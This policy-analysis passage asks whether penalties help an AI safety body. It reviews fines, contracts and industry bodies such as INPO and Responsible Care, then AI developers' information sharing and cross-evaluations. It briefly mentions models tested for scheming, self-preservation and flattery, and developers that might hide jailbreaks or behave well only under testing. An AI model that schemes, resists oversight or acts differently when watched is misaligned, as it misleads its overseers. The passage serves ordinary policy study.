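The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay behind with their children. The researchers counted late pick-ups for four weeks. Then six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late, while the other four had no fine.

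Before the fine, the six centres each averaged 8 late pick-ups a week. In the last four weeks of the fine, they averaged about 19. The centres then withdrew the fine, and the average was still about 19 over the next four weeks. At the other four centres, the average fell slightly over the whole period, from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data can't rule out either. The first is that parents may have learned from the fine that the centre would do nothing worse than charge them a small amount. Their contract didn't mention lateness, so before the fine, a parent who was often late might have worried that the centre would eventually exclude her child. Withdrawing the fine wouldn't have brought back that worry.

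Alternatively, the fine may have changed how parents saw lateness. Before it, they had perhaps thought of the teacher as generous and felt they shouldn't abuse her or his patience. Once lateness had a price, they could buy extra childcare without feeling guilty. When the fine ended, they may have still thought of the extra childcare as a service, which was now free.

A small fine could make an AI developer more willing to hide a jailbreak, for either of two reasons. If the developer feared that hiding one would get it excluded from the body and bring in regulators, it may take a contract that mentions only a small fine as a sign that the consequences would be milder. Its managers may also come to treat the fine as the price of keeping the jailbreak secret until after a launch.

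A fine backfires when it removes more reluctance to conceal a breach than it adds in expected cost. Suppose a developer's conscience and its fear of unspecified consequences deter it from concealment as much as a guaranteed loss of m dollars would. If a fine of F dollars reduces that deterrent to n, and a concealed breach is discovered with probability q, the fine makes concealment more attractive when qF < m − n. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, a $1 million fine adds an expected cost of only $250,000, so it backfires if it removes reluctance worth more than that. A $100 million fine would have to remove reluctance worth more than $25 million. Small fines for breaches that usually stay hidden are therefore the most likely to backfire.

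Gneezy and Rustichini agree that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. They mention American day-care centres where fines are much larger and proportional to the delay, and where few parents seem to be late, though they didn't study those centres systematically.

Later researchers tried to reproduce the result by describing a day-care centre to people online and asking how they would behave. Fines made people say they would be late less often, and when the fines ended, their answers returned to the original level. A second survey, about reporting income for tax, gave similar results. The researchers found very little sign that fines weakened people's social motives. People don't always do what they say they would, so the surveys don't refute the original experiment. But that experiment covered only ten centres in one part of one city, which is a narrow basis for expecting fines to backfire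 elsewhere.

### Contracts that end

Contracts can also make it harder to learn whom to trust. If a company keeps a promise that a court would enforce, its partner can't tell whether it is honest or afraid of being sued. More generally, according to Kuwabara, when enforcement is strong and conspicuous, people may attribute cooperation to the penalty instead of goodwill, and they may trust each other less once the penalty is gone.

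Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan tested this in a 2002 experiment, which Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes. One participant received $8 and could either keep it or pass it to a second person, in which case it tripled to $24. The second person could then split the money equally, $12 each, or keep $20 and return $4. A participant who cares only about money should therefore pass it on only if she thinks the chance of an equal split is above 50%.

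Participants made this choice four times. Some learned that the second person had chosen a binding contract, and all of them passed the money on. After two rounds, they learned that the second person had rejected the contract, and only about 40% still passed the money on. Among participants who never had a contract, about 86% passed the money on at first, and this share did not fall similarly in the third round.

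The contract gave participants no reason to learn whether the other person was trustworthy, so they had little trust to fall back on. But they also heard that this person had refused a contract he had previously accepted, which is suspicious in itself. The drop might have been smaller if the contract had expired or an outsider had cancelled it. While the contract lasted, cooperation was 100%, compared with 86% without it. An organiser who expects to keep the rules in force may accept weaker trust in return for more reports, but weaker trust is a bigger concern if the organiser plans to remove the rules once members know each other.

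Malhotra and Murnighan suggest using non-binding contracts, since these set expectations while leaving room for goodwill. Other experiments partly support this. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* cites four, including theirs, in which people often made informal agreements and kept them although they could have gained by breaking them. In *Are non-binding contracts really not worth the paper?* (2006), participants traded more under non-binding contracts than when contracts bound only some of them. These results give more reason to trust promises such as the White House Accord than the reporting game does, but the participants weren't giving up anything comparable to a lead over rival developers.

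### Contracts between companies

Studies of real companies mostly find that contracts and trust go together. In *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (2002), Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger studied companies that bought information services from outside suppliers. They surveyed senior managers, according to *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*, an article from Zenger's university, WashU. Managers with more detailed, customized contracts also tended to report more trust and cooperation with their suppliers, and they were more satisfied with the results when they had both.

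A survey like this can't show that the contracts produced the trust. Companies may take more care both in writing contracts and in building trust when a deal is important, as Macaulay's manufacturers did with their contracts, or they may sign detailed contracts mainly with suppliers they already trust.

Later research is broadly consistent with Poppo and Zenger's findings. In *Revisiting the Interplay between Contractual and Relational Governance* (2015), Zhi Cao and Fabrice Lumineau combined 149 studies and found that companies with more developed contracts also tended to have stronger relationships, and that both were associated with better results and less dishonest conduct. But many of these studies have the same difficulty separating cause from effect. In *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust* (2017), Lumineau notes a continuing debate over how contracts and trust affect each other.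 Imbert, in *Contractual Effects on Trust in Interorganizational Relationships*, also considers the question uncertain, and describes how researchers have moved from asking whether a contract exists to studying what is in it.

A contract's effect on trust seems to depend on the kind of clauses it contains. Researchers who examined the records of 102 business disputes distinguished clauses that control a partner, for example by threatening a penalty, from clauses that coordinate the work, for example by setting out who must tell whom about a problem. Companies with more control clauses tended to see each other as more competent but less well-meaning, and were less likely to continue working together, while those with more coordination clauses were more likely to continue. The study covered only companies that were already in a serious dispute, so the pattern may be different in relationships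 that go well.

For a safety body, a list of emergency contacts and a standard format for describing a jailbreak would be coordination clauses. Fines and surprise inspections would be control clauses. A three-day deadline for warnings would be both, because it tells members when to expect a warning and makes a late one punishable. Members could therefore write detailed rules for routine cooperation with little fear of crowding out goodwill, and limit penalties to conduct that goodwill is unlikely to prevent.

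### Which penalties are likely to help

The day-care fine and the first penalties that Ostrom recommends are both small, but people can learn opposite things from them. Parents paid the same amount each time they were late, so they could reasonably conclude that nothing worse would follow. In the villages Ostrom studied, an offender had reason to expect a larger penalty next time. A safety body that starts with a private reminder should say in advance what happens after the second and third breach. It should also say that members must still report after paying a fine, so that they can't pay to stay silent.

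Disapproval can also keep people from treating a penalty as a price. Fehr and Gächter's students lost money only when other group members had seen their contributions and paid to punish them. Members punished a student more the further her contribution fell below the average of the others. The parents, by contrast, found the charge on their monthly bill. A developer's managers may find it harder to treat a fine as an ordinary business expense if a neutral official has to explain the breach to their board of directors.

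Members may accept a penalty more readily if they chose it themselves, but the evidence for this is mixed. The groups that chose their own fines did best in Ostrom and colleagues' experiment. In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021) had groups play two otherwise identical contribution games at once, with enforcement in only one. Cooperation also rose in the game without enforcement, by up to 30% to 40% of the increase in the game with it, according to the working paper. Participants also came to expect more cooperation from others and became more willing to cooperate if others did, which is the opposite of crowding out.

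The effect of enforcement on the other game grew over time when groups chose the enforcement, but showed no trend when the experimenters imposed it. Additional tests indicated that the choice itself mattered less than how differently the chosen enforcement had developed over the rounds. Letting members choose a fine therefore doesn't remove the need to make sure that it works.

Almost all these experiments also involve conduct that was easy to observe. The students learned exactly how much each member had given, and teachers knew which parents were late. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether a fine makes a developer disclose a flaw that only its staff know about. They are more relevant to duties that others can check, such as answering an urgent call, keeping dated records or admitting an inspector.

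### Applying the results to AI developers

A fine can remove the guilt a parent may feel about keeping a teacher waiting, but a large company's lawyers probably already compare the cost of obeying a rule with the cost of breaking it. Fining a company therefore risks less goodwill, though a small fine also achieves little. Fines seem more likely to crowd out voluntary cooperation among engineers. If engineers need a lawyer's approval for every call to a rival's safety team because a mistake could lead to a fine, they may stop making the informal calls that no rule requires.

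A written duty to disclose serious defects to rivals can also help engineers persuade their own managers to do so. If shareholders ask why the company disclosed a defect, managers can more easily answer that a contract required it, and that the rivals have the same duty, than that the engineers thought it was right. The experiments can't measure this effect, because each participant decided alone and for herself.

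AI developers have a stronger motive to misuse penalties than the students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment did. In a questionnaire afterwards, the students gave a wish to earn more than cooperative members as one reason for punishing them. A developer that could fine a competitor, or cut it off from warnings, would have the same temptation with far more money at stake. This is another reason to leave decisions about penalties to a neutral recipient, even though the students managed without one.

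A safety body is more like the groups that stayed together than the groups of strangers, since a few large developers will deal with each other repeatedly. But those groups lost money for three rounds while they learned to cooperate, and nothing terrible could happen during those rounds. The members of a safety body might not have a harmless period in which to learn. Rehearsals may not fully substitute for one, because a developer that behaves well in an exercise may behave differently when a real report would delay a launch.

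The buyers and suppliers in contract studies are more like AI developers, since they are also organisations with managers, lawyers and shareholders. But developers are rivals, so they have more reason than most suppliers to doubt each other's goodwill, and they start with less trust for a contract to crowd out. No experiment or contract study described here tested penalties among a few competing companies that could hide dangerous information from one another.

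## What happened to joint safety bodies in other industries

Chemical companies, nuclear utilities, airlines and stockbrokers resemble AI developers more closely than students in an experiment do, because they can hide failures from one another and a failure at one can hurt the rest. The table compares four American arrangements that differed widely in how much they required of participants at the start. The aviation scheme is a government programme, but it deals with the same reluctance to report.

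| Arrangement | Founding event | Duties | Monitoring | Penalties | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemicals, 1989) | Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | Follow six codes of practice | Members' own reports; outside auditors from 2005 | Expulsion, in theory | Pollution fell no faster at members than elsewhere; perhaps fewer accidents |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO, 1979) | Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | Work towards INPO's standards and admit its inspectors | Inspections by INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | Embarrassment among peers and dearer insurance, with a regulator able to close plants | Far fewer emergency shutdowns, while regulation also tightened |
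| Aviation Safety Reporting System (1976) | Crash of TWA Flight 514, 1974 | None | Voluntary reports | None; reporters gain protection from some penalties | Well over a million reports; effect on accidents unknown |
| FINRA (2007; its predecessor dates from 1939) | Stock market crash of 1929 | Join, and obey the rules | Examinations and market surveillance | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Many penalties, but no comparable brokers outside the system |

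### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It also damaged the reputations of chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little about its reputation on its own. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association adopted Responsible Care and required every member to take part.

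Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to set up but not what results they had to achieve. For example, a company had to reduce its waste continually but could choose by how much, and a programme to save office paper could count. Each chief executive signed an annual report on the company's progress, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

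Responsible Care was close to what advocates of norms would recommend. The association held thousands of meetings a year where members could compare methods, and it hoped that leading companies would help the others or embarrass them into improving.

King and Lenox tested whether this worked, using the toxic-release reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data cover 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release in each branch of the industry and each year. They scored every plant by how far it was above or below that level, then averaged the scores of each firm's plants. They counted a firm as improving if its score fell from one year to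 the next.

Firms that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to join. After 1990, members improved more slowly than comparable non-members, by a modest 0.045 points a year, or about a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly improvement. When King and Lenox instead compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But that method relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to conclude that the programme slowed members' improvement, and are more confident that it didn't speed it up.

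The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after Responsible Care began, whereas members' rate rose by only about 2 points. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. Membership could also help protect a dirty company, which could point to Responsible Care after an accident as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

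If the firms that joined were already dirty, a simple comparison might make the programme look responsible for problems they had before joining. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, tried to separate the effect of membership from those earlier problems, using data on 3,278 plants over a longer period, from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs the company less because it has already done part of the work. When it joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, although nothing there has changed. Many such cases can show the effect of membership itself, as long as the clean-up in New Jersey doesn't also make it cheaper to reduce pollution in Louisiana.

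Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled out roughly four years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier draft of their paper, based on a smaller sample, found that members did no better than others on average, and some of its estimates put members' air pollution relative to plant size 7% to 9% higher. None of these analyses found that joining made a typical plant cleaner.

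Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. Economists who studied 2,963 chemical plants over the same years estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants.

Members may have done better on accidents because an explosion damages the company's own plant, injures its own staff and gets into the news, while a little extra pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, a voluntary body for AI could work well for failures that hurt the developer, such as an agent that deletes customers' files. It would be less reliable for harms that fall mainly on strangers.

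### Adding outside auditors

The trade association's representative responded to the pollution research by saying that a modern management system had replaced the programme's old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification, according to the student newspaper Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The association also planned to have outsiders certify the management systems. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete it by the end of 2007. Accredited auditors visited each company's headquarters and plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years.

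In a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) expected third-party certification to reduce pollution, but they could not detect a reduction. In the published version, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared how emissions changed at members and non-members once certification became compulsory, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either.

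A likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing pollution, not how much it polluted. A company could pass with high emissions if it had goals, procedures and records. The consequences of failing were also uncertain, because the association had never expelled anyone for breaking the codes. However, companies may have made their improvements before the auditors arrived, or certification may have had an effect too small to detect in these samples.

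The signatories of the White House Accord could repeat this mistake, because they haven't agreed on what their external auditors will measure. An auditor learns much less by confirming that a laboratory has a procedure for testing jailbreaks than by trying 500 jailbreaks on its model.

### INPO and its inspections

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the nuclear industry formed INPO on the recommendation of a panel President Carter set up, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined. Their executives believed that a second serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, which is why Joseph Rees called his study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

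INPO's main tool is the plant inspection. A team of its own staff and experienced people from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant, watching operators and maintenance crews work. The team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person, and INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Because the team members from other utilities work at plants, they can recognise a sloppy routine that a lawyer or accountant would miss, and they take good ideas home with them.

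INPO kept the ratings from the public, but at an annual meeting its president showed the utilities' chief executives how each plant had scored. Rees thought this mattered a great deal, because executives hated to see their companies near the bottom in front of people whose respect they wanted. Poor performance also cost the utilities money. They insured their plants through a mutual insurer, which they owned, and it considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums.

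Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by 1990. These shutdowns are a reasonable sign of trouble, since they happen when equipment faults or human errors let a reactor drift outside its safe limits. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators had more experience by 1990. No group of plants stayed outside INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemicals.

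### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant was a test of what INPO could do when a chief executive didn't respond to embarrassment. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a January 1988 letter to a committee of the company's board. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO found declining performance at the plant in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later it gave the plant the lowest rating, and Pate wrote to him that standards were "unacceptably low". Management reacted so defensively that Pate sent a second letter. In April 1986 he travelled to Philadelphia to discuss the operators' error with the reactor's control rods. That November the NRC's chairman also met the chief executive privately to express concern.

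On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to close after reports that operators had been sleeping on duty. The company's own investigators heard allegations that nearly all the control room operators had slept or been inattentive at some point in the preceding months. Some had played video games, and one witness described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

INPO had warned about the plant's management for more than two years, but the warnings hadn't led to enough change. It also seems to have missed the worst of the misconduct. After its October 1986 inspection, five months before the shutdown, it improved the plant's rating from 5 to 4. Operators are unlikely to sleep on duty while inspectors are present. An AI developer could similarly behave well during an arranged test, so a joint body would also need a way for employees to report what happens at other times.

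Philadelphia Electric continued to resist after the shutdown. Pate briefed the board's committee at its request in August 1987 and predicted that the company's recovery plan would not produce lasting change. INPO inspected the plant again in September and returned it to the lowest rating. When INPO's team presented further problems in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised. In December the company at first refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation, and Pate had to argue that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts. A written rule requiring companies to open their records would have helped him more.

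After the January letter, the chief executive retired early and Austin resigned. The NRC's staff proposed penalties against the company and the individual shift operators (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). The company's $1.25 million fine was the largest the agency had ever imposed on a utility (NRC, 1988). But the fine was probably small compared with the cost of buying replacement power for the roughly two years the plant stayed closed.

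INPO's appeal to the board probably helped to remove the executives, but it came five months after the NRC had closed the plant, when the board already had good reason to listen. Without the NRC, the directors might have accepted management's assurances for longer, as others at the company evidently had. SAFA would have no federal agency behind it, so its founders should not expect ratings and embarrassment to work as well as they did for INPO.

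### Insurance as a way to build a similar body

The oil industry had a chance to copy INPO after BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. The presidential commission investigating the spill considered a body whose safety evaluations would go to insurers and regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). In 2011 the industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbyist. That made the evaluators less independent of the industry than the commission wanted.

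Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, proposes a law requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophic harm, which would move them towards something more like the nuclear arrangement. Trout hopes the law would produce a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by a few large developers. The law would forbid a developer to meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns, since such an insurer could charge its owner a low premium.

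Insurance can make a company more or less careful. Suppose a disaster would cause $50 billion of harm, but the developer responsible has only $20 billion in assets. A precaution that costs $150 million a year would reduce the yearly chance of disaster by half a percentage point. The public should want the precaution, because it prevents $250 million of expected harm a year. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so the precaution reduces its expected losses by only $100 million a year, and it does better without it.

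Now suppose the law makes the developer insure the full $50 billion. If the insurer can see whether the developer takes the precaution, it can lower the premium by $250 million when the developer does. The precaution is then well worth its cost. If the insurer can't tell, the premium stays the same either way. The insurer would pay for any disaster, so the precaution saves the developer nothing. Economists use the term "moral hazard" for this weakening of the incentive to be careful. Trout argues that insurance makes an industry safer when the insurer's monitoring and pricing more than make up for moral hazard.

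Insurers can reduce their customers' risks by setting high deductibles, inspecting operations, refusing to cover a customer that ignores a safety standard, and paying for research that all their customers can use. But Trout acknowledges cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to treat safety requirements as a formality and hide information. A single insurer would have no competitor to undercut it. The owners of a mutual would pay for one another's disasters, so they would want it to inspect everyone thoroughly.

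Trout expects insurance to be most useful for catastrophes that harm people who aren't the developer's customers, because ordinary market pressure does little to prevent them. These are also the hardest risks to price. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, but nobody has comparable records of AI disasters. A mutual insurer might be unable to pay claims, since most of its money would come from the same few developers, and one flaw could affect several of them at once. A government guarantee could cover the shortfall, but it would again weaken the incentive to be careful.

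Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the research. The proposal also depends on legislation, because the developers are unlikely to form such an insurer on their own. Insurance could provide a joint body with inspections and financial penalties, but only after a government required companies to buy coverage.

### Protecting pilots who report mistakes

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction while approaching Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's. Similarly, an AI developer that patches a jailbreak without telling its rivals leaves them unaware of a flaw their own models may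 share.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report mistakes, but few wanted to confess to an agency that could suspend a pilot's licence. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to receive the reports instead. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details, look for patterns, and alert the industry to urgent hazards.

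A pilot who reports also gains some protection. The FAA may still find that he broke a rule, but it will waive the fine or suspension if he sent his report within ten days and the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime or an accident. He loses this protection if the FAA has found another violation by him in the past five years.

In the reporting game, protection raises R, the payoff when both sides report, whereas a fine lowers the payoff from concealment. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.6, a developer reports without a fine only if the chance of discovery is at least about 67%. If protection raises R to 4, the required chance falls to about 22%. Members of a body that can't monitor one another well might therefore gain more by making reports safer than by arguing over the size of a fine.

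NASA has received well over a million reports, so the protection evidently encourages people to use the system. It is harder to say whether the reports have prevented many accidents. Pilots choose what to report, so the number of reports about a hazard doesn't show how common it is. Airline safety has improved greatly, but better training and equipment, such as ground-proximity warning systems, also contributed.

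On the Deepwater Horizon, by contrast, about 46% of crew members surveyed a few weeks before the explosion thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, describes the survey.

Pilots value the aviation scheme's protection because the FAA can punish them if someone else reveals their mistake. A developer that faces no penalty for hiding a flaw, however, gains nothing from a promise not to punish it. It may still want protection from lawsuits and from rivals' use of the information, but those threats come from outside the body, and only a law can remove most of the risk of being sued. A detailed account of a jailbreak may also reveal a trade secret, which a pilot's report rarely does.

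Individual engineers are in a position more like pilots'. An engineer who reports that her company has hidden an incident risks her job. A joint body could let her report to a neutral recipient, who would remove her name and ask the company about the incident. Her employer might still guess who reported it, especially if only five people knew.

### FINRA and the force of law

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress regulated the sale of shares and then let brokers do much of the enforcement themselves. A 1938 law allowed them to form associations supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the National Association of Securities Dealers registered the following year. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA, which Hassabis took as his model for overseeing AI.

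FINRA can examine its members' records, fine them, suspend them and expel them, though the SEC must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. A broker can't avoid a fine by resigning, because federal law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to belong. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading company Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million to customers. A voluntary association could not easily have collected that much, because Robinhood could have left.

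These powers have not prevented serious failures. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had neglected to police dealers who kept the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide. The association agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board reported that staff had failed to properly investigate years of warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a multibillion-dollar fraud. A body may have the legal powers it needs and still be too lenient with important members or too slow to follow up complaints.

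FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, so outsiders can study what happens after misconduct. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of these found another job in the industry within a year. Reputation alone is therefore a weak penalty when some firms will hire people whom others have dismissed. The study can't show whether misconduct would be more common without FINRA, since there is no similar group of advisers outside its rules.

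### What separates the successes from the failures

All four arrangements followed a disaster or a crash, which helps explain why they exist but can't explain why some worked better than others. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found such codes only in industries that the public or the government considered untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. AI developers are trying to build joint bodies before a disaster on the scale of Bhopal. This could save many lives, but members may feel less pressure to accept burdensome duties.

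Limited competition probably helped INPO. American utilities in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, and state commissions usually let them charge customers for reasonable safety costs. A utility in Georgia lost nothing by telling one in Ohio how to prevent a pump from failing. AI developers compete directly with one another, so INPO's success is weak evidence that they would share as openly.

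However, competition need not reduce safety where regulation is strong. From the late 1990s, many American nuclear plants passed to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found no sign that safety deteriorated at these plants, and some measures improved. The new owners still had to satisfy the NRC, and a plant closed for safety problems earns nothing. Brokers also compete hard, but FINRA can enforce the same rules on all of them.

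Backing from a regulator seems to matter more. King and Lenox attribute some of INPO's success to the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice disclosed its assessments to the NRC, which then inspected the plants and ordered one of them to shut down. Chemical companies also had a regulator, but the Environmental Protection Agency enforced the law, not the Responsible Care codes. Having a regulator may therefore not be enough unless it can act on what the joint body finds.

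The oil spill commission similarly concluded that the offshore industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, but that government could not do the job alone. It wanted chief executives to put pressure on one another. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes also tend to have impartial checks and a forum where members can revise the rules.

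Results are also easier to improve when people can measure the right thing. By 2009 BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. But an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and another on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 in 2010. BP had been counting slips and other personal injuries while paying too little attention to the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. An AI safety body could make the same mistake by counting the minor jailbreaks its members report and treating a decline as proof that catastrophic failures are becoming less likely.

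Four cases are too few to separate these influences reliably. INPO had little competition, a powerful regulator and good measurements all at once, so we can't tell from its record which mattered most. The choice of cases may also be misleading, because bodies that collapse early leave fewer records and attract fewer researchers than those that survive.

Secrecy also distorts the record. INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold copies from a public-interest group. Confidentiality may have made utilities more candid, but it also means that much of the favourable evidence comes from people to whom INPO gave access. Responsible Care has a worse reputation partly because the law made chemical plants publish their emissions, which let outsiders check its claims. An AI safety body could keep the details of jailbreaks secret and still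 publish how many serious flaws each member reported, how long that member took to issue warnings, and how many of its flaws outsiders found first.

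## How AI developers have behaved without enforceable duties

AI developers' own record covers only about two years, but it involves the companies and the kind of secret at issue here. In most of the recorded cases, the developers faced no known penalty for refusing to cooperate. If norms grow from working together, the developers should have become more open as they gained experience, but if goodwill fails under pressure, they should have held back whenever openness threatened a product or a lead over rivals.

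### What the Forum's members have shared

The agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025 does not require any of them to share information. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that they have done so anyway, and mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. The Forum also drew on the agreement to write guidance and build test data for "dual-use" prompts, questions about biology or hacking that either a researcher or an attacker might ask. The private channel for sharing information was still open in June, when the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), mentioned it in testimony for a hearing on AI.

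Advocates of norms would expect this pattern, in which rivals start to share without a duty and then find more to do together. But the update includes no count of warnings and no named case. Its description would fit six members that each sent a warning every week, or one member that sent all the warnings to the other five. Readers also can't tell how serious the flaws were or how long a member waited before telling the others. The Forum could publish the number of warnings from each member without revealing any technical detail, so that outsiders could see whether sharing was growing.

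In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that some of the same companies were pooling information about model copying. Through distillation, a developer can cheaply copy some of a stronger model's abilities by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. *Frontier Model Forum*, a business blog post and a weak source, reports that the effort began on 6 April and that the Forum's three most prominent members were targeting Chinese laboratories that systematically copied their models.

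If these reports are right, rivals can work together without the threat of a penalty when they have a common opponent. However, a developer that warns the others about a copier doesn't have to admit that its own model is dangerous. All three companies lose business to the copier, and each gains if the others block it too. In the reporting game, T would then be no higher than R, so the companies would share even if they distrusted each other and cared nothing about the future. So their cooperation against copying is weak evidence that they would disclose an embarrassing flaw of their own.

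### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic took a larger risk in the summer of 2025 when they tried cross-evaluation, in which each ran its internal safety tests on its rival's publicly released models. They published the results on 27 August, and OpenAI called the exercise the first of its kind.

OpenAI tested whether Anthropic's Claude 4 models followed the right instruction when two conflicted, resisted jailbreaks, and avoided making up facts. It also tested them for scheming, which means pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, attempts at self-preservation, help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests or human oversight.

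*Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, from PYMNTS, reports that each company found problems in the other's models. OpenAI found that the Claude models handled conflicting instructions well and usually recognised when they were uncertain. They did less well against jailbreaks, and their results on scheming varied widely from test to test. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be as well aligned as its own models or better, but saw "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially related to misuse. Models from both companies had some trouble with flattery.

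The two companies published together, so neither had to admit weaknesses while the other kept quiet. They also relaxed some of the outer safeguards around their models so that the tests could reach the models themselves, which a company would be unlikely to do for a rival it expected to cheat.

However, every model in the exercise was already on the market, and a rival could have run many of the same tests as an ordinary customer. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had launched Opus 4.1, and each said its newer model did better. Neither company let the other examine a model before its launch, when a bad result would do the most damage to its developer.

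OpenAI called the exercise a pilot in its announcement, and it is unclear whether the companies have repeated it. A single round can't establish a norm that would require a company to explain itself to the others if it skipped the next round.

AI developers may be more willing to let a neutral outsider test their models than a competitor. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in an outside assessment described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Meta took part even though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards, so a company may accept outside testing without accepting shared rules.

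### A pledge that a rival matched

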